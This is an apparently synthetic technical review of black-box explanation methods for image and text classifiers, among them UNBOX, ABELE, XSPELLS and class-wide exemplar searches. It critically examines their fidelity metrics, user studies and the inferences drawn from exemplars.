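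These are good results for a method that uses only the classifier's scores, leaving aside whether similarity to a class name measures fidelity at all. On class names and training captions, UNBOX ranked first with ViT and second with ResNet50. But WWW did better on validation images with both classifiers, and by a wide margin with ViT. UNBOX's lead over WWW on ResNet50 class names is also small, given that UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs.

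The comparison somewhat favours UNBOX. CLIP-Dissect and WWW are meant to label individual units, so the researchers got five words per class by combining the output's label with the labels of four units from the layer before it. A unit in that earlier layer may respond to fur or wheels, and a correct label for it will not be very similar to "tiger" or "jeep". UNBOX also used a newer image generator and a far larger language model than DEXTER, so its higher scores don't show that written feedback works better than gradients. Testing that would require running both methods with the same generator.

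An ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, covered ten classes. With neither the store of successful prompts and words nor the intensity signal, similarity was 0.50 to the class name and 0.30 to the training captions. Adding only the intensity signal raised similarity to the captions to 0.60 but left similarity to the class name unchanged. With both parts, both of these similarities were 0.90, and similarity to validation images was 0.87.

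The store clearly matters, but the test doesn't show why, because UNBOX normally takes its final five words from the store and removing it changes both how the method searches and how it reports its findings. The ten classes also seem to have been easy. If they were among the original 30 and the classifier was ResNet50, the other 20 would have to average about 0.51 for the overall score to be 0.64.

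### Using the words to correct a biased classifier

*UNBOX* also tests whether the words are good enough to repair a classifier. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on average by using the background, but it fails on waterbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men.

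For this task, the search starts from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity", and the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.9. LLaVA, a model that describes images, lists five details of each high-scoring picture, and the most frequent details become the description. These details include "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers then use CLIP to find training images that look more like the description of the opposite class, and retrain the classifier to do well on its worst group.

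| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Retraining with UNBOX's words | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Retraining with DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Retraining with the true groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Using the words worked almost as well as knowing the true groups, but it lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 91.0% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 90.9% on CelebA.

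However, only the search for words is black-box. The repair requires the training images and retraining, so an outsider could find the problem but would need the developer to fix it. The test of the words is also easy, because anyone who knew that the photographs showed birds on land and on water could have guessed "water" and "branch" and made the same repair with CLIP and retraining. A harder test would use a bias unknown to the researchers running the search.

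### A low threshold, a high cost and a missing study

In the standard setting, a prompt counts as successful once the classifier gives the chosen class a probability of 1%. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1%. The 1% threshold is far below the usual 95%, and the classifier may still give another class 99%. The intensity signal also reaches zero at 1%, so any prompt above that score gets instructions for tiny changes, whether it scores 2% or 90%.

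The search has a stricter rule for stopping early: the classifier must choose the right class for ten pictures in a row. But a search that never meets this rule still returns its five best words after 1,000 steps. *UNBOX* doesn't report how many searches stopped early or what scores the final words reached. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether a word produces confident exemplars or barely passes the threshold.

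Each step of UNBOX's search takes about 15 seconds on two high-end H100 graphics processors, so a full 1,000-step search takes a little over four hours, and covering every ImageNet class could take up to 174 days. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per class on three H100s, and the latent search of Barbalau and colleagues took a fraction of a second. Most of UNBOX's time is spent generating images and running the language model, so its gap with the latent search is smaller when measured in calls to the classifier. UNBOX makes one call per step, plus one for each word it tests separately. The steps account for at most 1,000 calls, about four times the latent search's average.

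UNBOX lists human validation among its contributions and says this validation shows that its descriptions are accurate and meaningful, but it reports no participants, questions or ratings. DEXTER's study can't supply the missing evidence, because it tested a different method on different pictures. So far, the only evidence that people find UNBOX's words helpful is the researchers' own examples.

ResNet50 often predicted "snorkel" for images of water and marine animals that contained no snorkel. ViT could predict "space bar" for an image of someone typing, whether or not the key was visible, and "library" for a classroom. The support for these readings comes from heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. Someone without access to the model's gradients would have to check them another way, for instance by generating typing scenes with and without the space bar.

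The researchers also describe a failure with "howler monkey". Many of ImageNet's howler monkey photographs have dense foliage in the background, and the researchers suggest that the classifier relies on textures and shapes that are hard to put into words. Changing the prompt then barely affects the score, so the search has little to guide it.

A lack of words may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the animal itself has a name. In DEXTER's tests, the classifier recognised none of 100 pictures generated from the prompt "a picture of a howler monkey". Those tests used an older generator and another version of ResNet50, but they suggest an easy check: generating pictures from the animal's name first. If the pictures look like howler monkeys and still score badly, the classifier relies on something else. If they don't look like howler monkeys, the problem is in the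 generator.

### Other searches led by language models

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gives a language-model agent, SAIA, more freedom. SAIA forms a hypothesis about what a model relies on, then generates and edits pictures to test it. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low, all containing the target object. If the scores don't separate the two sets well enough, SAIA starts again with what it has learned. UNBOX doesn't test pictures with the feature removed, so it can find features that raise a score but can't show that the score falls without them.

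To test SAIA against known answers, its developers also built 130 models that each relied on a chosen attribute, such as a bird detector that gave lower scores to birds away from a beach. Over repeated rounds, SAIA's conclusions became better at predicting which pictures would score high. SAIA had a modest advantage over rival methods when the reliance was strong, with a language model judge preferring its descriptions about 60% of the time.

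The researchers then built ten models that relied on two attributes. SAIA found both in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stopped after finding the first attribute. UNBOX's store of words should help because it keeps several cues at once, but nobody has tested it on models whose attributes are known in advance.

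*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop to label single units inside a network. A language model takes a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five images of it, and the unit's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score. Ten rounds take six to nine minutes per unit. The method needs the unit's activations but no gradients, so it could use a class score in place of the activation.

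For about three quarters of the units, the best label was already on the starting list of ImageNet class names, and the language model found a better one for the rest. UNBOX therefore needs a similar comparison with a fixed word list. Generating and scoring images for 1,000 common nouns would take as many model calls as UNBOX's longest search and would need no agents. If the best five nouns described a class about as well as UNBOX does, the written feedback would add little.

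### What words and latent codes can each find

Word search can make large jumps. In one example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, the best concepts for a unit were "pool table" with a score of 0.88, "dumbbell" with 0.72 and "barbell" with 0.62. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. An evolutionary search that makes small changes to a picture of a pool table would be unlikely to arrive at a weightlifter. Word search is therefore well suited to finding objects, activities and settings, including surroundings unrelated to what defines the class.

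Language models can also get stuck on one theme. In the same example, seven more rounds found nothing better, and two of them repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were already on the list. The search had narrowed to exercise and stopped exploring whatever had made pool tables score well.

Latent search can follow differences that are hard to name, such as the stages between an 8 and a 9 in the mixtures of Booth and colleagues. It is also better suited to targets that call for small adjustments, such as an even split between two classes. A prompt corresponds to many different pictures, and changing one word can change all of them.

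Searches that aren't limited to words can also reach higher activations. LINE's pictures usually activated units more than DEXTER's did, but often less than DiffExplainer's, which contain abstract patterns. Zaigrajew and colleagues regard these patterns as artefacts of searching with gradients. They may be, but the units do respond to them, and a method that can only draw nameable things would never show this. LINE also failed on one unit that responds to graduation clothes, which the researchers attribute partly to its starting list containing nothing related.

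A description in words can look more definite than it is. DEXTER and LINE gave the same word for only two of 15 units important to the classes "jeep", "daisy" and "rifle". For about five others the words were close, such as "pistol" and "revolver". But for one of the jeep units DEXTER gave "truck" and LINE gave "european fire salamander", and for one of the rifle units they gave "rifle" and "grand piano". A unit can respond to several unrelated things, so both words may be partly right. For this reason, Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend publishing the whole list of scored concepts, which would also be sensible when describing a class.

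Searching through text prompts also requires a language model that can describe the subject and an image generator that can depict it. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect difficulties with medical and satellite images, for which good general-purpose generators may not exist. A classifier of retinal photographs is more likely to be explained successfully by a latent search with a generator trained on such photographs, provided the generator can depict the signs of disease.

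## Exemplars and counter-exemplars for a single decision

The searches described so far are about a whole class. But someone whose comment a website has removed as hate speech, or a doctor looking at a photograph that a classifier has labelled "melanoma", wants to know about one decision. Typical melanomas may have little in common with that photograph. A local explanation starts from the given case and contrasts nearby exemplars, which get the same label, with counter-exemplars, which get a different one.

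*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind for images, called ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars). It needs only the classifier's labels, not its scores.

### From one image to a rule and back

ABELE's generator is an adversarial autoencoder. It is similar to a VAE, but a discriminator pulls the codes towards a chosen distribution by learning to tell the encoder's codes from codes drawn from that distribution. After training, the discriminator can also score how plausible a new code is, from 0 to 1. ABELE then works as follows:

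1. The encoder turns the image x into a latent code z.
2. A genetic algorithm generates a neighbourhood of codes similar to z. It aims for a mix of codes whose images get the same label as x and codes whose images get another.
3. The discriminator rejects codes that score below 0.5. The decoder turns the others into images, and the classifier labels them.
4. ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the codes. Each branching compares one number in the code with a threshold, so the path that z follows through the tree gives a rule, which is a list of conditions that z meets.
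5. ABELE looks for counter-rules, which are paths that lead to another label and break as few of the rule's conditions as possible.
6. It draws random codes and keeps those that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule. The discriminator checks them, and the decoder turns them into exemplars and counter-exemplars.
7. For the heat map, it subtracts each exemplar from x and takes the median difference at each pixel.

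As described, step 6 checks new codes against the tree but doesn't run the classifier on their images. If the tree is wrong about a code, an exemplar may belong with the counter-exemplars. One more classifier call per image would prevent this.

Unlike the gradient maps described earlier, the heat map shows the median difference between x and its exemplars at each pixel. Guidotti and colleagues read a difference near zero as a sign that the area must stay the same for the label to hold, and a larger one as a sign that it can change. In one of their examples, a nine can have a more compact loop, but its leg has to stay. This reading is too strong. If half the exemplars are lighter than x at some pixel and half are darker, the median is about zero and the pixel looks essential even though it varies freely. A pixel also looks essential if the decoder always draws it the same way, whether or not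 the classifier uses it.

### A rule in two dimensions

Suppose a code has only two numbers, and a classifier labels the image with code z = (0.6, 0.5) a nine. The method generates nine neighbours:

| Label from the classifier | Codes |
|---|---|
| Nine | (0.7, 0.2), (0.5, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.9, 0.6) |
| Four | (0.2, 0.5), (0.1, 0.1), (0.0, 0.8) |
| Seven | (0.8, −0.4), (0.5, −0.6) |

The best first split separates the fours from the rest. Their first numbers are at most 0.2 and all the others are at least 0.4, so the tree puts the threshold halfway, at 0.3. A second split, at −0.1 on the second number, separates the nines from the sevens. The rule for z is therefore

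z₁ > 0.3 and z₂ > −0.1 → nine

There are two counter-rules, and each breaks one condition. If z₁ ≤ 0.3, the label is four, and if z₁ > 0.3 but z₂ ≤ −0.1, it is seven.

The code (0.4, 0.6) satisfies the rule and gives an exemplar, while (0.2, 0.6) satisfies the first counter-rule and gives a counter-exemplar. The two codes differ only in z₁, so comparing their images shows what z₁ changes near the border. If the loop is closed in the exemplar and open at the top in the counter-exemplar, the gap is a plausible reason for the change from nine to four. Guidotti and colleagues show a real case in which images close to a four still count as nines as long as the top of the loop is connected. A gap there produces a four, and a lower part that is too thin produces a seven.

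The tree labels all nine neighbours correctly, but it may still have the border wrong. Suppose the classifier's border between four and nine is sloped, with nines where z₁ > 0.2 + 0.2z₂. This fits every label in the table. But at z₂ = 0.9 the border is at z₁ = 0.38, so the classifier labels (0.35, 0.9) a four while the tree labels it a nine. The errors get worse further away. The code (0.6, 3) has the same first number as z and satisfies the tree's rule, but the classifier labels it a four.

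### Fidelity and the other measures for images

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For each dataset, they used a random forest and a neural network as the black boxes. They trained the autoencoders on 8,000 of each dataset's 10,000 test images and kept the other 2,000 for the explanations.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
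|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the random forest | 96.9% | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy of the neural network | 99.2% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Numbers in a latent code | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reconstruction error, training images | 39.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 |
| Reconstruction error, new images | 43.6 | 30.2 | 45.1 |

The errors are root mean squares, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, the error more than doubles on new images, so the autoencoder had partly memorised its training photographs. The published exemplars are all digits and clothes, so readers can't tell from them whether CIFAR-10 exemplars are recognisable.

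In this work, fidelity is the share of codes h in the neighbourhood H for which the local tree's label T(h) matches the label the classifier gives to the decoded image G(h). The fidelity of class-wide exemplars is a different measure, because they have no tree.

Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE with LIME, a widely used method that hides parts of an image and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. ABELE had higher fidelity for the random forests on all three datasets. LIME was slightly ahead for the neural networks, although its results varied much more from image to image. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE is more faithful overall, but the two methods were tested on different kinds of images. ABELE's tree predicted labels for decoded images, while LIME's linear model predicted them for images with parts missing.

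The formula also scores the tree on the neighbourhood it learned from. A tree with no limit on its depth can memorise any set of distinct codes and reach 100%, as the small tree above did. A fairer measure would score the tree on neighbours not used to fit it.

Guidotti and colleagues measured stability by dividing the change in the heat map by the change in the image, so lower is better. For the neural network on MNIST, ABELE averaged 0.38 between similar images, LIME 1.48 and plain gradient maps 0.39. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.58, 1.92 and 0.47. ABELE is much more stable than LIME but no more stable than the simplest gradient method. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a map that ignored the image would be perfectly stable.

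A masking test measured how often the classifier's label stayed the same after the pixels that each heat map rated lowest were replaced. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 whatever the replacement colour. On MNIST it did well with grey or white but badly with black, so the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of colour.

Nobody outside the team judged the exemplars. Instead, the researchers gave each unseen image the label of its nearest exemplar or counter-exemplar. ABELE did better than two methods that pick real images when each method supplied one to four examples, but its advantage disappeared with more. This test measures whether exemplars help to recognise the true class, whereas an explanation should help people to predict the classifier's answer, including when that answer is wrong.

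### The same method for short texts

*Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) adapted the approach to tweets and short reviews. Its method, XSPELLS, uses a VAE that encodes each text as 500 numbers. The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, which process a text in sequence. XSPELLS draws 600 random codes, keeps the 200 closest to the original as the neighbourhood, decodes them into sentences and labels these with the classifier. If one of the two labels makes up less than 40% of the neighbourhood, XSPELLS adds interpolated codes to balance the labels. It then fits a decision tree.

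The exemplars in XSPELLS are the five closest neighbours that follow the same path through the tree as the original and get the same label. The counter-exemplars are the five closest that break the rule defined by that path and get the other label. XSPELLS also lists the five most frequent words in each group, in place of a heat map.

The five closest counter-exemplars may be nearly the same sentence. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, therefore choose a set S that maximises

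|⋃ₐ NNₖ(a)| − λ Σₐ d(a, z)

where a runs over the chosen texts, NNₖ(a) is the set of the k candidates nearest to a (including a itself), and d is the distance between codes. The first term counts the candidates that the chosen texts cover between them, so a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. The second penalises distance from the original. The researchers set k to 5 and λ to 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance to the closest candidate.

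Finding the best set exactly would be slow, so the method adds one text at a time, with the penalty doubled. The penalty for a text at distance d is then 2λd = d/d₀. A text three times as far away as the closest candidate must therefore cover more than three new candidates to be added. No text can cover more than five, so a text five or more times as far away can never be added. The chosen sets scored higher on this formula than the five closest texts did, as expected of an algorithm designed to maximise it, but this doesn't show whether readers find them more useful.

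The 2020 experiments used two datasets, one of tweets labelled as hate speech or neutral and one of positive and negative film reviews. The extended version added YouTube spam, false political statements and questions sorted by type. Average fidelity on the two original datasets was:

| Dataset and classifier | XSPELLS, 2020 | LIME, 2020 | XSPELLS, 2022 | LIME, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, random forest | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.71 |
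| Hate speech, neural network | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.37 |
| Film reviews, random forest | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Film reviews, neural network | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

In the extended version, XSPELLS's fidelity hardly changed, while LIME's fell from 0.91 to 0.21 on the same kind of classifier and data. With only two labels, reversing every LIME prediction would raise its fidelity to 0.79. The 0.21 may not measure agreement with the classifier. LIME's software reports how much of the variation in the classifier's scores its linear model accounts for, and mistaking that measure for fidelity could explain values this low. The large lead over LIME in the extended version is therefore poor evidence for XSPELLS.

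The figures for XSPELLS may also reflect memorisation. A tree that can split on any of 500 numbers can easily separate 200 neighbours by chance. With the default settings that Lampridis and colleagues report using, the tree has no depth limit and should score exactly 1 on its own neighbourhood. The reported averages are slightly below 1, so the experiments probably differed from the description, perhaps by setting some neighbours aside.

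### Sentences that drift from the original

A more serious difficulty is the quality of the decoded sentences. The researchers measured reconstruction error as a distance between the weighted words of a text and those of its reconstruction, where 0 means the same words and 1 means none in common. They tried three autoencoders:

- One that learned from separate texts had errors of about 0.95 on both the hate-speech tweets and the film reviews, so they gave it up.
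- One whose training data included the texts to be explained had errors between 0.26 and 0.59.
- Optimus, a large autoencoder that had already learned from Wikipedia, had errors between 0.76 and 0.95 after further training on each dataset.

The 2020 article reports errors of 0.26 and 0.59 for an autoencoder supposedly trained on separate texts. In the extended version, the autoencoder reached errors that low only when trained on the texts to be explained, so the earlier figures are doubtful as a measure of performance on new texts.

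Lampridis and colleagues argue that Optimus keeps a text's meaning while changing its words, but it does so only sometimes. When the neural network labelled "Check out this video on youtube" as spam, one exemplar was "check out my black dubstep video". LIME gave its highest weights to "check" and "out", which points to the same phrase and gives the user less to read. For the question "What is money made of", the exemplars from Optimus included one about the third largest city in America. That sentence can't explain why the question about money was classified as it was, no matter how well the tree predicts the sentence's label.

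XSPELLS was also slightly less stable than LIME in most of the extended comparisons. No people took part in either evaluation, and the researchers say a user study is still needed.

### Skin lesions and a survey of users

ABELE was tested in a user study on photographs of skin lesions. For *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) trained the classifier, a ResNet50, on images from the ISIC 2019 challenge, a public competition with 25,331 labelled photographs in eight classes. Its average accuracy across the classes was 83.8% on images held back from training but 48.8% on the official test set. Part of the drop may come from test images that belong to none of the eight classes.

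An ordinary adversarial autoencoder failed on these photographs because it kept producing the same few images (mode collapse). The researchers got a usable one by starting with images of 7 × 7 pixels and doubling the size in stages to 224 × 224. They also added noise and let the discriminator compare whole batches, so it could reject those that were too uniform. The final codes have 256 numbers each. Reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest, so the exemplars are probably least reliable for the rarest lesions.

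The survey, described in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021), had 156 participants, including doctors, other scientists and people without relevant training. Each of its ten questions had four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two classes.
2. They saw an image with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100.
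3. They rated it again after seeing ABELE's explanation.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped and how far they trusted them.

In the first part, participants chose correctly 82.0% of the time on average. People with a medical specialisation reached 91.3% and the others 78.7%. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help with classification, at least for experts. But guessing would give 50%, and no group did the task without explanations, so we can't tell how well the specialists would have done from the photograph alone. The others could have succeeded by matching the lesion to the most similar pictures, without learning anything about the classifier.

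Average confidence in the classifier's labels rose from 67.7 to 77.1 after participants saw the explanations. The sixth question was a trap in which the label was wrong and the explanation supported it. Participants were suspicious at first, with an average confidence of 53.1, but the explanation raised their confidence more than on any other question, by a reported 21.95%. The researchers suggest that people reject a single piece of wrong advice but adapt when further wrong advice agrees with it.

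For a doctor, this is the most important result in the survey, because the explanation made a wrong diagnosis more convincing when it should have made it easier to catch. The exemplars probably described the classifier accurately, since it did put those images in the wrong class, but participants seem to have treated them as evidence about the lesion. A single trap question can't show how common this is, but it is enough to rule out higher confidence as a measure of a good explanation.

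Medical experts' average confidence fell from 78.0 over the first five questions to 56.2 on the sixth, and recovered only to 64.0 over the last four. Among all participants, it recovered almost completely, from 60.0 to 66.7. The experts' lower confidence over the last four questions may reflect lost trust, as Metta and colleagues conclude, but those images may also have been harder. A second group that saw the same questions without the error would have separated the two explanations. Participants could also skip questions, so the averages may not all describe the same people.

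Both experts and non-experts found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. This may be because, with eight classes, a counter-exemplar shows only one of seven alternatives.

### When to ask about one case, and what to check

A local explanation suits someone who has to accept, check or contest a particular decision. Class-wide exemplars are a better start for finding a bias across a whole class, because the neighbourhood of one image may not contain the feature that matters elsewhere. XSPELLS needs about 200 model calls per text, slightly fewer than the evolutionary search averages for one exemplar. However, a local method needs an encoder to find the latent code of the given case, and a standard GAN doesn't have one. Fitting a tree is optional, since related methods such as xGEMs move through the latent space towards another class without one.

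The first step should be to run the classifier on the reconstruction of x. The neighbourhood surrounds the reconstruction, not the original, so if the two get different labels, the explanation concerns a different decision. This check takes one call and should not be skipped when reconstruction errors are as high as those of Optimus. Reading 20 random neighbours is also quick and would expose sentences about cities in an explanation about money.

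The rules themselves are unreadable. For one benign mole, ABELE's rule had six conditions, such as number 7 in the code being above −1.01 and number 99 being at most 0.07. The counter-rule classified the lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, if number 7 was at most −1.01. In a later example from *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024), the classification changed from carcinoma to vascular lesion once number 219 rose above 0.07. The researchers intend such rules for the software, not the doctor.

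Changing one latent number at a time and decoding the results can suggest what that number controls, as in the two-dimensional example. If raising number 219 makes the lesion redder and changes nothing else, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the number controls redness. Often several features will change at once, because the autoencoder isn't trained to make each number control a single visible property. In that case, the counter-exemplar shows that some combination of changes flips the label, but not which changes were necessary.

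The tree's rule holds only near the case it came from. To measure how far it holds, one can draw new codes at increasing distances from z and record how often the tree and the classifier agree at each distance. If agreement is 95% close to z and 60% a little further out, the rule may help explain this one lesion, but a doctor shouldn't apply it to the next patient.

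## Drawing conclusions about the model from its exemplars

Unlike a decision tree fitted around one case, exemplars for a whole class don't give a rule that one can check against the classifier, so someone has to look at them and propose what the classifier has learned. Barbalau and colleagues did this for a classifier of census records and one of film reviews. In each case they drew plausible conclusions that their exemplars don't establish, although a few extra model calls would have tested those conclusions.

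### Four census records

The census data is Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict from 14 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The black box is a random forest with a test accuracy of 85.1%. Always answering "low income" would score about 75%. The generator is a VAE with a four-number code, trained on the half of the training data that the forest did not use.

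Barbalau and colleagues print two exemplars for each class:

| Income class | Sex | Age | Native country | Education | Education number | Hours per week | Occupation | Marital status | Relationship | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Male | 28 | Mexico | 5th–6th grade | 0 | 19 | Other service | Never married | Other relative | 315,124 |
| Low | Female | 19 | United States | Some college | 10 | 24 | Other service | Never married | Own child | 393,950 |
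| High | Male | 48 | United States | Doctorate | 19 | 64 | Professional | Married | Husband | 105,785 |
| High | Male | 38 | United States | Professional school | 15 | 84 | Professional | Married | Husband | 45,519 |

All four people are white, work in the private sector and have no capital gains or losses.

Barbalau and colleagues infer from these records, and from others they mention but don't print, that the forest relies on age, education and working hours. They add that all the high-income exemplars are men born in the United States, while the low-income ones are people born in Mexico, which they take as a sign of bias.

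Part of that description doesn't match the table. One of the two low-income exemplars was born in the United States. She also has some college education, which is the median level in the dataset according to YData's *census report* (2025), a statistical profile of 32,561 of the records. The median age in those records is 37, which is about the age of one of the high earners described as older.

The larger problem is that eight of the 14 columns separate the two low-income records from the two high-income ones. These include marital status, occupation and the final weight, a number the census attaches to each record to make the sample represent the population. The reasoning that picks out age would also pick out the final weight. The forest may rely on it, since a random forest can use almost any column, but four records are not enough to conclude that.

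The features that don't vary across the exemplars are no more informative. None of the exemplars has a capital gain, but neither do 92% of the people in the data. The forest may still respond strongly to capital gains, which the generator rarely produces.

### What would have appeared anyway

About 67% of the people in YData's profile are men and 90% were born in the United States. If sex and birthplace are roughly independent, two records drawn at random, without a classifier, will both be US-born men 36% of the time. The probability of drawing only men by chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are eight exemplars, and the probability of drawing only US-born people doesn't fall below 5% until there are 28.

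Mexico is a better candidate, because only 2% of the people in the data were born there. The chance that two random records include at least one person born in Mexico is 4%. But Barbalau and colleagues chose which exemplars to print, and they don't report how many they generated or how many of those listed Mexico as the birthplace.

Even a large number of Mexican-born exemplars could be due to the generator rather than the forest. Suppose the forest responds to very low schooling and ignores country of birth. If people with only primary schooling in the data are often from Mexico, the VAE will have learned this, and a search for low schooling will return people from Mexico as well.

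The education numbers are more direct evidence that the generator makes errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists 16 levels of education, from preschool to doctorate, and the education number encodes the same levels. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives its range as 1 to 16, as does YData. The exemplars have values of 0 and 19. A record for someone who left school after 5th or 6th grade should have a 3, and one for someone with a doctorate should have a 16.

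The VAE can make this error because it has one output layer for all the numerical columns and a separate one for each category. Nothing forces the two versions of a person's education to agree or keeps the number within its range. The starting codes probably make such errors more common, since most of them lie well outside the region the VAE learned to decode.

The error matters less for the doctorate than for the low earner. The trees' thresholds lie between values in the training data, so a 19 takes the same path through every tree as a 16, and correcting the number would not change the forest's score. A 0 takes the same path as a 1, which stands for preschool, so the forest has scored a person with 5th- or 6th-grade schooling in one column and preschool in the other. Before drawing any conclusion from this record, one should change the 0 to the correct value, 3, and score the record again,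 which takes one call.

### Film reviews and the word "not"

The second classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It is a small recurrent network trained on part of the Large Movie Review Dataset, which has 25,000 reviews for training and about as many for testing, none of them neutral. The classifier's test accuracy is 85%. The generator, a VAE for sentences, was trained on a separate part of the data.

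Most of the positive exemplars are ordinary praise. But the classifier also labeled "the film is well paced and it is not that good" positive and "the film is not that bad" negative, each with more than 95% confidence. Barbalau and colleagues conclude that the classifier responds to words such as "good" even when they are negated, and that it doesn't seem to handle contrasts.

This finding is more useful than anything in the census table because the sentences suggest a specific mechanism. They are still weak evidence for it, partly because Barbalau and colleagues selected the exemplars. The sentence about the well-paced film also contains praise unrelated to negation, and "well paced" might be enough for a high score. "Not that bad" is faint praise at best, and a classifier that never saw a neutral review had little chance to learn how to classify it. "Negative" is not an absurd label for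 it, though the classifier's near-certainty is clearly wrong.

Alternatively, the classifier may treat "not" as one more negative word rather than ignore it, since reviewers who disliked a film probably use it more. The printed exemplars fit this explanation too, because "not" appears in more of the negative ones than the positive ones.

Four short sentences can distinguish these possibilities: "the film is good", "the film is not good", "the film is bad" and "the film is not bad". Each way of handling "not" predicts a different pattern in the classifier's confidence that the sentence is positive:

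| How the classifier handles "not" | "Not good" compared with "good" | "Not bad" compared with "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Same | Same |
| Counts it as a negative word | Lower | Lower |
| Reverses the next word | Lower | Higher |

The important comparison is between "not bad" and "bad". If the classifier only adds up a score for each word, "not" should shift the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount in both comparisons. Log-odds are better than raw confidences for this test because a confidence near 0% or 100% has little room to move further in that direction.

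One can also test how the classifier handles contrast by comparing its scores for "it is a good movie but it is not worth a watch" and "it is not worth a watch but it is a good movie". English speakers usually give more weight to what follows "but", so a classifier that has learned this should give the second version a higher score. If both versions score the same, the classifier probably doesn't use the order of the clauses.

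The result from one set of sentences could be a fluke, because the classifier may respond unusually to "film" or "good". Testing "not" with ten pairs of adjectives and five sentence frames takes 200 calls, fewer than the average search for one face. It would also help to add the edited sentences to the end of full reviews, because the classifier learned from whole reviews and may handle negation badly in isolated sentences without making many mistakes in normal use.

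### Comparing exemplars with unsteered samples

For features that the generator varies by itself, such as the sex of a person in a census record, the first test is to compare the exemplars with the prior. In an invented example, 60% of the generator's unsteered samples are men, and 90% of the exemplars for "high income" are. The model then prefers men to women by a factor of 6, because the ratio of men to women rises from 60:40 to 90:10. Dividing 90% by 60% gives only 1.5, because it leaves out the fall in the share of women.

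Call a sample accepted if the classifier gives it at least 95% for "high income". Bayes' rule gives the share of men among the accepted samples:

P(man | accepted) = P(accepted | man) · P(man) / P(accepted)

The same rule holds for women. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(accepted), and rearranging gives

P(accepted | man) / P(accepted | woman) = [P(man | accepted) / P(woman | accepted)] ÷ [P(man) / P(woman)]

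With the invented numbers, this is (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4) = 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 unsteered records, 600 describe men and 400 describe women. If the classifier accepts 60 of the 1,000 and 90% of those are men, it has accepted 54 men and 6 women, which is 9% of the men and 1.5% of the women.

If 90% of the unsteered records had also been men, the factor would have been 1, and the exemplars would have looked the same. Exemplars alone therefore can't show a preference, however many there are.

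The factor is also very uncertain when there are few exemplars. If 9 of 10 exemplars are men, the 95% interval for the share of men is 55% to 99.7%, so the interval for the factor is 0.8 to more than 200. If 90 of 100 are men, the interval for the factor is about 3 to 13.

### Why the calculation needs sampled exemplars

The derivation assumes that the exemplars are a fair sample of everything the classifier accepts. The simplest way to get a fair sample is to draw codes from the prior, score the generated examples and keep those above 95%. This takes about 17 classifier calls per exemplar in the invented example. It could take thousands for a class that the generator rarely produces, so a Markov chain sampler such as the one in Bayes-TrEx becomes more practical.

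The factor means something slightly different with Bayes-TrEx. Booth and colleagues weight candidates instead of using a cut-off, so it compares the average weight given to men with the average given to women. The chain also has to run long enough to visit both groups in the right proportions.

An optimised exemplar is the highest-scoring candidate the search finds, so exemplars can come from one group even if the classifier accepts both equally. Suppose it accepts one man in ten and one woman in ten, so the true factor is 1, but the best men score 99% and the best women 97%. The evolutionary search of Barbalau and colleagues returns the best code in its final population. If that population contains both men and women, the search will usually return a man. 100 runs might produce 95 men, and the formula would then give a factor of nearly 13.

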